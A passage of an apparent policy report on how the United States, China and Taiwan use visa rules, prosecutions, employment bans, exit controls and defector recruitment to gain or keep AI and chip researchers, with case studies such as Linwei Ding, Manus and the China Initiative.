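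Among American colleges with falling international enrollment, 88% cited the visa process as a reason and 60% said students were choosing other countries, according to Hindustan Times' *India remains top source of international students in US, but numbers drop*. These are administrators' opinions about students of all nationalities. The drop was concentrated in master's programs, where foreign enrollment fell by 22% in 2025/26, while the number of foreign doctoral students rose by 3%. Frontier laboratories recruit many of their researchers from doctoral programs, so the drop in total enrollment overstates the immediate loss to AI research.

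*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, gives better evidence of cause. It uses scientists' CVs and publications to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others before and after relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. Both groups became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. This reduces China's gain from American restrictions, but the United States still loses the students.

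Researchers in China also began to cite American work less, though American citations of Chinese work did not fall. The economists found no resulting drop in productivity among scientists in China, but ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6% less productive. The study measures the effect of political tension, including the prosecutions of that period, so it can't isolate the effect of any one visa rule. It also ended before Proclamation 10043. Still, this is a poor result for a policy meant to slow Chinese science, because the measured loss of productivity was in the United States.

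### Moving the work instead of the worker

When a company can't bring a worker into the country, it may employ the person abroad. Glennon studied this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). In 2004 the annual limit on new H-1B visas for companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000. She used government data on multinationals' foreign subsidiaries to compare companies that had relied heavily on the visa with those that had not. She also used the 2007 and 2008 lotteries that decided which visa applications went forward.

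Companies that lost access to visas expanded abroad, mainly in Canada, India and China. They added roughly 0.4 foreign jobs for each visa they failed to get, and the most international companies added about 0.9. The study covers skilled workers in general, few of whom did AI research. Frontier laboratories may find it harder to move work abroad because they want their teams close together and guard their methods.

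Work that American companies move to Beijing may help China, unlike work they move to Canada, because employees in Beijing gain experience they can later take to a Chinese company without crossing a border. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and many of its former staff went on to lead AI work at Chinese companies.

The recent H-1B fee may have similar effects. The White House says requests to process H-1B visas at consulates abroad fell by nearly 97% between the 2025 and 2027 application seasons. It attributes the drop to both the fee and a new lottery that favors better-paid workers. The figure does not show where employers moved the work. Financial Express' *Trump extends $100K H-1B fee for another year* (2026) reports that some large users of the visa are expanding in India, but does not estimate how much of that expansion the fee caused. The lottery should help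 AI laboratories, since they pay far more than most other applicants.

### Qian Xuesen

People who warn against expelling talent usually cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at Caltech. He advised the US military during the Second World War and then went to Germany to question Wernher von Braun and other rocket engineers. In 1950 the US government accused him of Communist ties and withdrew his security clearance. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles and space program. Rehman quotes former Navy Secretary Dan Kimball, who called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

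Rehman presents the case as a lesson about exclusion, but the United States also kept Qian from leaving for five years. When he tried to go in 1950, officials stopped him, seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. They then began deportation proceedings but forbade him to leave because they feared what he could do for China. He was confined to the Los Angeles area for most of that time, until Washington let him go during negotiations over Americans held in China.

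The delay may have had some value, since Qian spent five years away from secret rocket research and China couldn't use him. But in 1950 China was fighting in Korea and had little of the industry it needed to build missiles, so he might have achieved little there before 1955. The policy also turned a man who had served in the American war effort into a determined opponent. Letting him keep his job would probably have kept him out of China for longer.

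It is also hard to establish how much China gained from Qian's return. From 1957 the Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and advisers, and the first missile China launched, in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet design. But Soviet specialists had left by then, and in 1964 China successfully tested a longer-range missile of its own. Qian organized the work and trained many of the people who did it, but other scientists had also returned from abroad.

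Qian's case shows that someone the United States can replace may be key to a less advanced program. The American missile effort had plenty of other experts, but China had hardly anyone with his experience. The case can't show how often a returnee makes such a difference, since historians remember Qian because his program succeeded. It is also a weak guide to China's AI industry today, which has thousands of trained researchers and several companies near the frontier.

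### Could Washington have delayed DeepSeek?

Impeding the return of about 50 of DeepSeek's 200 researchers, as Frazier suggested, would have caused a long delay only if they were key people. They were cited more often than their colleagues, which suggests that they were more experienced or better known. However, most of them had only one year in America on record, and The Economist found that no core contributor to R1 held a foreign degree. Both findings count against Frazier's idea.

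DeepSeek could probably have found substitutes, too. Blocking someone's return before they join a company does less damage than removing them later, because the company doesn't yet depend on their knowledge of its code and models. It loses only the difference between that person and the next-best candidate. Suppose that each of the 50 did 30% more work than a substitute would have, and that substitutes would have done as much as the other 150 colleagues. The team would have taken about 19.4 months to do what it did in the 18 months between the company's founding and R1, a delay of about six weeks. If each of the 50 did twice as much as a substitute, the delay would be 4.5 months.

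Timing is a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and many of the 50 may have left the United States before then, when no official could have known which students would later join it. To keep those 50, Washington would have had to hold back far more people. About 59,000 Chinese students and recent graduates in mathematics and computing were in the United States in 2025/26, so the 50 would have been fewer than one in a thousand of even a single year's group.

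The government has some legal power to stop foreigners from leaving. Section 215 of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets the president regulate departures as well as entries. A Cold War regulation, still in force, lets officials stop a foreigner from leaving if a potential enemy could use that person's scientific training against American defenses, though the person can demand a hearing. Officials used similar powers against Qian and more than a hundred other Chinese scientists and students in the early 1950s.

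Using that power against AI students today would be much harder to defend. The government would have to persuade a court that somebody who had studied language models and might join a commercial company was a military threat. Courts have recently read section 215 narrowly. The government cited it to defend the H-1B fee, but Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?* reports that the Massachusetts judge found it didn't authorize a tax. Frazier raises constitutional limits on interfering with freedom of movement when he discusses relocating American experts for their protection, but he doesn't apply them to the DeepSeek researchers.

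Ordinary visa powers would not have helped, because they remove people or keep them out. A student who loses a visa must leave, and a researcher refused entry stays in China or goes elsewhere. Forcing people to stay would also deter future students who want to be free to go home, including many who would have chosen to stay.

An offer of permanent residence and a good job could have persuaded some of the 50 to stay without any order. But those who came for one year may have been visitors with a degree to finish or a job waiting in China. The offer would have had to reach them before they decided where to build a career.

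## What does legal pressure on researchers achieve?

Visa rules apply only to foreigners. Criminal, export and employment law also apply to a state's own citizens, but they are mostly unenforceable abroad, because an American judge can't stop a researcher in Hangzhou from going to work. Legal pressure therefore mainly keeps knowledge from reaching the rival. It takes people away from the rival's program only if they are citizens of the acting state or have property, family or plans there. China also uses the law mostly on its own people, for instance by banning some of them from traveling abroad.

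The main American tools differ in what they forbid and whom they reach.

| Tool | What it forbids | Whom it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Economic-espionage charge | Taking trade secrets to benefit a foreign government (up to 15 years in prison) | Employees with access to secrets |
| Trade-secret charge | Taking trade secrets for anyone's commercial benefit (up to 10 years) | Employees with access to secrets |
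| Civil suit | Taking or using a company's secrets | Former employees and their new employers |
| Grant-disclosure case | Hiding foreign posts or money from a US funding agency | University researchers |
| US-persons rule | Helping to make advanced chips in China without a license | US citizens, residents and companies |
| Employment ban (proposed) | Working for a Chinese AI company | US citizens |

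Trade-secret law works best against copied files, because copying leaves evidence. It does little to protect tacit knowledge, since an engineer who remembers which training methods failed has taken nothing that a prosecutor can easily show to a jury. The US-persons rule and the proposed ban forbid the work itself, so they can also keep tacit knowledge from a rival.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known AI prosecution concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The files described the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains large models. A Chinese startup offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. Prosecutors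 said that while he was promoting it in China, he had an intern use his Google identification card so he would appear to be at the office.

In January 2026 a jury took only three hours to convict Ding, a former Google engineer, on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge threw out the seven convictions for economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding had dealt with Chinese companies, which, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out, are not the same as the Chinese government.

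The judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison on the remaining seven counts. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction. Earlier sentences were similar. A chip engineer who used Broadcom's secrets at a Chinese startup got eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. A former Uber executive got 18 months for theft from Google's self-driving program, in a case with no link to China. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, but a link to China does not seem to have made the penalty much harsher.

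The prosecution ended Ding's career and, according to his lawyers, Zhisuan no longer operates. The prosecution probably didn't delay any Chinese frontier AI program, because Zhisuan was a young startup selling training software. Ding also had nearly two years to pass on the files, since he began copying them in May 2022 and a grand jury didn't indict him until March 2024. Any larger benefit has to come from deterring others, which the judge mentioned when he refused to let Ding serve his sentence at home.

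In October 2026 the State Department instead sanctioned companies. Its targets were Zhisuan, a Chinese startup investor called MiraclePlus that it accused of funding Zhisuan, and three of the investor's affiliates. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The legal basis was a 2022 law that the government had first used that February, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. Sanctions can hurt a buyer whom no American court can reach. They don't require a conviction or proof that a foreign government benefited, which also makes mistakes more likely. If they make Chinese investors wary of founders who arrive with an American company's files, they may reduce theft without threatening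 engineers who have taken nothing.

### Lawsuits over departing staff

AI companies increasingly sue each other when employees leave, and a temporary court order can keep someone out of a job long before any trial. In September 2025, a judge temporarily barred a former xAI engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that the engineer no longer had its files, according to CCN's *Elon Musk*. The engineer denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says the engineer never worked there.

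xAI had less success against OpenAI itself. The same judge dismissed that suit for good in June 2026, as Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reported. She held that asking candidates about their past work is routine and doesn't show that an employer wanted secrets. Apple sued OpenAI and two of its own former employees that July, and OpenAI countersued in November. OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it and that Apple is trying to intimidate others who might follow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

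These suits may slow the movement of people between American companies, but they work poorly against another country. A Chinese laboratory with no American office or assets can ignore an American injunction, so the suit would affect only an engineer who wanted to return to the United States.

### Taiwan's raids on recruiters

Chinese manufacturers have recruited Taiwan's chip engineers for years, and Taiwan mostly puts pressure on the companies that recruit them. Its law requires Chinese companies to get approval before they operate on the island and bars them from chip design altogether. Investigators say many pose as Taiwanese or foreign companies, or open offices without permission.

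Between July 13 and August 4, 2026, 330 Taiwanese agents searched 64 locations and questioned 114 people about 17 Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent*. A similar operation in March 2026 covered 11 companies, and one in March 2025 included SMIC. Since 2020, Taiwan has investigated 166 cases of suspected hidden Chinese ownership and won 36 convictions, according to TechRadar's *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership*.

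The raids make it harder for Chinese companies to employ the many engineers who would not leave Taiwan. An engineer willing to live in Shanghai can usually still take a job there. New cases keep appearing, which suggests that the companies consider the engineers worth the risk, although investigators may also have become better at finding hidden offices. Nobody has published an estimate of how many engineers would have left without the raids.

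### The 2022 rule on "US persons"

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. It also barred "US persons" from supporting advanced chip production there without a license, even if they shared no secrets. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and American companies. The rule applied to plants making logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometers or below, working memory of 18 nanometers or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers.

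The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA responded to the legal pressure within days by pulling their engineers out of the flash-memory maker YMTC, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, took its American engineers off development work, and the Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked American employees in core technical positions to leave.

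Others kept their jobs and changed their nationality. The founder of AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of etching machines, had spent years in Silicon Valley before he started the company. He was an American citizen in 2022, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. The United States lost whatever legal power over him his citizenship had given it.

It is hard to establish whether losing these people slowed the companies, because the companies lost access to American machines in the same week. YMTC went from 128 to 232 layers between 2020 and 2022 but reached only about 270 by early 2025. That looks like a slowdown, though a shortage of American etching tools could explain all of it. AMEC's revenue nearly doubled, from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 9.1 billion in 2024, as Chinese plants replaced the foreign machines they could no longer buy. SMIC's 7-nanometer processor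 appeared in a Huawei phone less than a year after the rule.

The toolmakers' field engineers were probably the most serious loss, since they knew how to keep particular machines running and YMTC had few people who could replace them, whereas the executives had deputies. In 2023 the Commerce Department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, so the rule then applied mainly to Americans employed by Chinese companies.

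### Should Americans be free to work for Chinese AI companies?

Rehman favors a ban on US citizens working for Chinese AI companies, which would extend this approach to AI. He argues that it makes little sense to withhold chips and investment from Chinese companies while letting them hire leading engineers from OpenAI, Meta or Google. He compares engineers who take such jobs to the retired Western fighter pilots who trained China's air force for high pay, and he wants people who work for ByteDance, Alibaba or Meituan to face the same public disapproval. He also suggests that countries such as South Korea may need a similar ban.

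Senator Josh Hawley proposed a broader ban in January 2025. His bill would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese companies and universities, including a good deal of ordinary academic collaboration. The Commerce Department took a much smaller step in May 2025, warning that Americans may need a license to help train AI models for Chinese companies if they know the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

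A ban on U.S. citizens working for Chinese companies would have its clearest effect in Silicon Valley, where those companies can hire Americans who would never move to China. Most of these Americans would find another job nearby, so the Chinese companies would lose them with little harm to the United States. But the ban would miss most of the people who have taken American experience to China, because they are typically Chinese nationals. It could also discourage Chinese researchers in America from becoming citizens, since naturalization would bar them from jobs they might later want. Those who already have American passports could give them up, as AMEC's founder apparently did.

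The legal basis is also uncertain. Congress gave the Commerce Department power over what Americans do abroad mainly to stop the spread of weapons, and the department defended the 2022 rule by arguing that advanced chips help develop weapons. That argument would be harder to make for an engineer who improves a shopping assistant at Alibaba.

Beijing could respond by forbidding its citizens to work for American AI companies. That might be the most damaging consequence, since American laboratories depend on Chinese-educated researchers far more than Chinese laboratories depend on foreigners. Many would refuse to comply, but Beijing could pressure their families in China.

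### The China Initiative

The largest test of how legal pressure affects scientists is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It was meant to speed up trade-secret cases and to find what officials called non-traditional collectors, meaning researchers in laboratories and universities through whom Beijing obtained technology. Over time, prosecutors brought more cases against academics who had failed to report Chinese posts or funding to American agencies.

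The department never published a full list of the cases. MIT Technology Review compiled its own in December 2021 and found 77 cases with nearly 150 individual defendants, 88% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 included a charge under the main trade-secret and espionage statute, while 23 concerned research integrity. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. That figure understates the government's success rate in court, because many of the other defendants were still awaiting trial or were in China, where the government couldn't arrest them.

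The cases against academics went badly for the government. A judge acquitted a University of Tennessee engineer in September 2021 after the jury failed to agree. Prosecutors dropped their charges against an MIT professor a year after his arrest. A jury convicted a University of Kansas chemist, but the trial judge and then an appeals court between them overturned every count. Prosecutors did convict a Harvard chemist who had lied about his Chinese funding. He served six months of home confinement and in 2025 took a full-time post in Shenzhen.

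Apart from the prosecutions, the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American medical research, asked universities to investigate scientists with undeclared foreign ties. Science magazine reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists the agency had identified lost their jobs, though few of them were criminally charged.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 professors of Chinese descent at American universities, taken between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. An advocacy group collected the answers, and worried people may have been more likely to respond, so these concerns may be less common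 than the results suggest. The survey also measured thoughts of leaving, and far fewer researchers actually leave.

Stanford researchers reported that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. The pandemic and better offers from China came in the same period, and departures had been growing since 2010, so the Initiative can't account for the whole increase. In AI the effect seems to have been small, since few of the researchers in Carnegie's follow-up left.

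Studies of productivity compare the people most exposed to the investigations with similar scientists. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 113,000 scientists in the United States. After the medical investigations began, those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, and the gap was wider in measures that took citations into account. If a third of American AI researchers suffered the 2 to 6% loss in productivity that Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found, the country would lose the equivalent of one to three weeks of its total AI research over three years.

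The Initiative's defenders say that its critics consider the harm it did but not the thefts it prevented. The FBI's director said in early 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology. A Chinese intelligence officer received a 20-year prison sentence for trying to obtain General Electric's jet-engine technology. The head of the Justice Department's national security division said in December 2020 that more than 1,000 researchers linked to the Chinese military had left the country after a few arrests and a round of FBI interviews. Universities also began to check foreign ties much more carefully.

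Legal pressure has therefore very likely deterred some theft, but nobody knows how much would otherwise have occurred. It is also unclear whether the 1,000 departures were a success, because those researchers took home whatever they had already learned. One stolen training method could be worth more than a few weeks of lost work, so the productivity figures alone aren't enough to dismiss the deterrence argument.

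Some evidence suggests that Chinese research suffered as well. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) compared researchers in China who had American coauthors with those who had European ones. After the Initiative began, the papers of those with American coauthors declined in quality, especially among the most productive researchers. The likely reason is that they lost their American partners. A government could have caused that loss by restricting joint projects, without arresting professors. Even the former US attorney whose office charged the Harvard chemist wrote in December 2021 that the Initiative had lost its focus and that the Justice Department should shut parts of it down.

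### Who can stay safe by obeying the law?

Legal pressure seems to drive researchers away mainly when honest ones can't tell how to avoid it. A Google engineer who doesn't copy files has little reason to fear being prosecuted as Ding was, and a Taiwanese engineer can ignore raids on unlicensed recruiters. Trade-secret prosecutions and Taiwan's raids can therefore continue for years without driving many people abroad, although they keep only some of the knowledge from leaving. During the China Initiative, by contrast, a professor couldn't be sure which old affiliation might lead to an arrest, and the people under suspicion were mostly of one ethnic origin. For some of them, moving to China became the safer choice.

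Employment bans are clear enough to obey, and the 2022 rule led people to leave Chinese companies faster than any prosecution has. But a ban forces each person to give up either a job or a nationality, and those with the closest ties to China are the most likely to keep the job. A narrow ban on hiring Americans inside the United States would avoid most of that problem, because it would cover Chinese companies' Silicon Valley offices without forcing anyone already in China to make that choice.

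## How do states hold on to their researchers and protect them?

A state can respond to these measures by keeping its researchers at home, guarding them, or both. China relies mainly on travel controls. It reportedly requires selected AI researchers and executives to get permission before they go abroad, and it has extended the rule to some of their families. The American government has much less power to stop its citizens from traveling, so American proposals focus on security.

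### China's exit controls

China has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies for years. Private AI companies, where many of the country's best researchers work, had more freedom, but this changed in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Measure | Whom it affects | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice not to visit the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press report |
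| May 2026 | Approval before any trip abroad | Selected people at private AI companies | Unnamed sources |
| September 15, 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | Any Chinese citizen who breaks them | Published regulation |
| Late September 2026 | Approval for relatives' trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources |
| October 16, 2026 | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Companies that transfer the technology abroad | Published draft, with registration already required |

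The 2025 advice was not a ban. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists data leaks, technology theft and poaching as the reasons. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their trips but didn't necessarily need approval.

By May 2026, China had extended its travel curbs to founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Officials were choosing people by their individual importance to the country and not just by rank or employer, so they seem to be trying to identify key people. It is unclear how many people the curbs cover.

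Four months later, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some executives needed approval even for short trips. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time. There was a recent precedent in the rare-earth industry, where trial rules in parts of China make relatives of core staff apply well before traveling and bar the staff from joining similar foreign companies for three years after they leave (Asia Times, 2026). A researcher whose family is at home has a strong reason to come back, so officials can approve a conference trip with less risk that the researcher will stay abroad.

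### The Manus case

Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In July 2025 it announced that it had moved to Singapore, and *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) says the company laid off staff in China as part of the move. Meta bought the company in December for about $2 billion and said Manus would close its Chinese operations. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese authorities quickly announced a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

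In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing. The Financial Times reported that officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave the country. They could still travel inside China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Both men lived in Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Meta maintained that its deal with Manus was legal.

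On April 27 the commission published a one-line order that prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. This was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under security-review rules from 2021, according to Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, in *The Meta-Manus deal*. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. By September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). A month later its parent company raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026).

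The order is public, but the report of the travel ban relies on the newspaper's three unnamed sources. If they are right, the ban gave Beijing leverage over a company that had already left the country. The founders had gone to Beijing for the meeting, and officials could keep them there while deciding what to do about the deal. It is unclear how much this contributed to the outcome, since Meta earned more than $18 billion from customers in China in 2024 and so had its own reasons to comply.

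The reversal also couldn't undo whatever Meta's staff had learned from the Manus team in about five months. But Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, so its sale would hardly have slowed a Chinese frontier program. Beijing probably cared more about discouraging other startups from doing the same. Some founders may instead decide to leave earlier, take their families and not return when an official invites them to a meeting.

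### What the published law allows

The September regulation is narrower than the travel rules Bloomberg describes. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the Commerce Ministry and other central departments stop a citizen from leaving China if the person has violated export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit on the ban. Officials must explain their reasons in writing and say how to appeal, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception they could easily apply to an AI researcher.

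Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, point out that the regulation creates no general duty to get approval and that a person's job or employer isn't enough to justify a ban. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organization specializing in export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly. It connects the article to the Manus founders and thinks the article provides a basis for bans even when nobody has broken a specific rule.

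The text supports the lawyers, but the disagreement may not matter much in practice. A 2013 law already lets central departments stop any citizen from leaving if they believe the departure may endanger national security or interests, even if the person has broken no rule. That law is the more plausible legal basis for the reported approval list.

China's internet regulator has said the new rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But political scientist Chong Ja Ian says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define the offenses vaguely and that only actual cases will show outsiders how the rules are used.

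The October draft could greatly widen what counts as a violation. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of model weights and source code above certain thresholds, such as having 2 trillion parameters or ranking among the world's top ten models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that it covers unpublished architecture designs and techniques for more efficient training. A senior researcher knows many of these designs and techniques without copying a file. The government took comments on the draft until November 15, according to dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026).

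If the final version keeps this scope, a researcher who moves to an American company and explains such a technique to new colleagues might be breaking Chinese export law. China could then use Article 4 to stop the researcher from leaving after a later visit. Song and Guan already advise companies to check whether oral communication could count as a transfer, and to review cases of staff joining foreign competitors. ChinaTalk says the draft effectively turns the Manus decision into a general rule, because a company's sale to a foreign owner would need a license even after the company had moved to Singapore.

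### What does it cost to hold people in place?

Exit controls work against foreign job offers and attempts to recruit defectors, because in both cases the researcher usually has to leave the country. They also give foreign governments fewer chances to question or arrest a researcher abroad. They have no effect on moves between Chinese companies, such as the four prominent departures from DeepSeek.

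China probably saves only a modest amount of labor by keeping researchers from leaving. Suppose that a laboratory of 300 would otherwise lose three people a year to foreign companies, that each does five times as much work as an average colleague, and that replacing them takes a year. By the simple formula for delay, each year's losses would set the laboratory back by about nine days. Keeping their knowledge from an American competitor could be worth much more, since it might spare the competitor months of failed experiments.

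Travel restrictions mostly burden people who aren't on the list yet. Bloomberg warns that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. Someone who expects to need permission after a first big success has good reason to take a foreign doctorate or job before then. Others may choose a field where success wouldn't restrict their travel, or avoid senior roles that would attract officials' attention.

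Even a small reaction of this kind could cancel the benefit. Assume that the list has 1,000 people, that 2% of them would otherwise take jobs abroad each year, and that each is worth five newcomers. Controls that stopped all 20 departures would keep the equivalent of 100 newcomers a year. If 10,000 young researchers choose each year where to start their careers, the policy loses more talent than it keeps once it drives away more than 1% of them. These numbers are assumptions, and the approval rule is too recent for migration data to show the real effect.

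The benefit also comes sooner than the harm. A senior researcher who stays is useful immediately, while a student who emigrates might have needed five or ten years to become as valuable. A government that expects the next few years to decide the AI race could therefore accept a policy that weakens its talent pool in the 2030s.

East Germany is an extreme example of people hurrying to leave before a border closes. About 19,000 people fled to the West in June 1961 and about 30,000 in July, as fears grew that the government would shut the remaining route through Berlin. In August it began building the Wall, which stopped most emigration, so harsh exit controls can work on the people who are still inside. China's young AI researchers are under much less pressure to leave than East Germans were, but they have years to decide.

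The controls may also discourage experienced researchers from returning. A Chinese engineer at an American laboratory who takes a senior job in Beijing now risks losing the freedom to travel, and a spouse and children may face the same restriction. China could lose the people its companies have tried hardest to recruit. Few researchers in Carnegie's follow-up returned, but several of those who did became founders or senior executives, so losing even a few returnees could matter.

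### Protecting researchers in the United States

Companies also had reasons to improve security in 2026 that were unrelated to foreign states. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that in April a man threw a firebomb at an AI chief executive's home and then tried to force his way into the company's headquarters. Large companies can pay for bodyguards, but Frazier worries about lesser-known experts and those at startups with less money, and he proposes three ways for the government to help.

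The most ambitious proposal is a voluntary program modeled on witness protection, in which US marshals guard witnesses and their families around the clock, move them and usually give them new identities. Frazier doubts that AI experts would change their names, but some might agree to move. For example, a researcher who works remotely from a rural area could move to a city with more police. Moving many researchers to the same city would save money but make them easier to find.

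Frazier estimates that witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 per person a year and accepts that protecting people who keep their names would cost more. The difference could be very large. A witness with a new identity is safe mainly because nobody knows where they are, while a researcher who keeps publishing and going to the office needs guards. Keeping one guard on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, and $80,000 would barely pay for one. At $800,000 a person, protecting 1,000 researchers would cost $800 million a year, which is only about 0.1% of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

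The government could instead subsidize the laboratories' own security, such as background checks, entry badges and guards at the office. This raises fewer concerns about civil liberties, and Frazier thinks companies might compete for staff by offering better protection. But the subsidy would do less to protect researchers at home or while traveling. A company that already spends billions on compute may use it to pay for guards it would have hired anyway, so the money would do more good at startups and universities.

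His third and smallest proposal is a channel for laboratories to share information with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security. Senior staff would tell the agencies about planned foreign trips, worrying emails and suspicious activity. An agency that knows of similar approaches at several companies could warn the next target. This would cost far less than bodyguards, but it would work only if researchers trust the agencies with the information.

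Frazier himself gives a reason for distrust in the case of Nikolai Vavilov, who was in more danger from his own state than from any foreign one. Vavilov was one of the leading geneticists of the early 20th century and traveled widely to study crops. The Soviet government was keeping a file on him by 1929, arrested him during a research trip in 1940, and let him die in prison three years later.

Such a channel would also gather information similar to what Chinese authorities collect. China first required researchers to report trips and later required them to get approval. American courts would make that step much harder, and Frazier insists that any relocation be voluntary. But the agencies could still use reports about travel and contacts to open investigations. Frazier wants clear accountability and suggests consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog,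 although it had lost its quorum a few months before he wrote.

Chinese-born researchers, many of whom remember the China Initiative, would have the most reason to avoid reporting to the FBI. Someone who tells the FBI about a trip to see their parents in Shanghai can't be sure whether the agent will treat it as a safety matter or as grounds for suspicion. If these researchers don't report, the agencies will hear least from the people Beijing is most likely to approach. Congress could reduce the problem by barring investigators from using the reports against the people who make them, except in cases of serious crime.

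## Can a rival's scientists be induced to defect?

A state can ban its researchers from traveling, but a foreign government may still persuade some of them to leave in secret. From 2005 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to slow Iran's nuclear program this way. Most public information about the campaign comes from American officials, some of whom had reasons to make it look successful.

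### The "Brain Drain" program

Intelligence services usually want defectors for their information. With Iran, the CIA also wanted to take people away from the nuclear program. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA has recruited Iranians to defect* revealed the operation, which CIA officials called "the Brain Drain", in December 2007. It reported that the agency had drawn up a list of dozens of people whose departure would do the most to slow the program.

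The plan made sense only if few people in Iran had the necessary know-how, and there was some reason to think so. La Tercera's *Exagentes de la CIA frente a la opción nuclear en Irán* reports that the CIA believed Iran had bought outdated plans from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan and had never designed the centrifuges it needed to enrich uranium. A program that starts from someone else's drawings may have only a handful of people who understand them well.

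Defectors could expect a new home abroad and financial support for life. Journalist Daniel Golden reports that the CIA also tried to bring out their wives and children, and paid for the children's education through graduate school. One centrifuge engineer reportedly agreed to defect only if he could study for a doctorate at MIT. Golden heard this from a former intelligence officer, and two academics confirmed parts of it.

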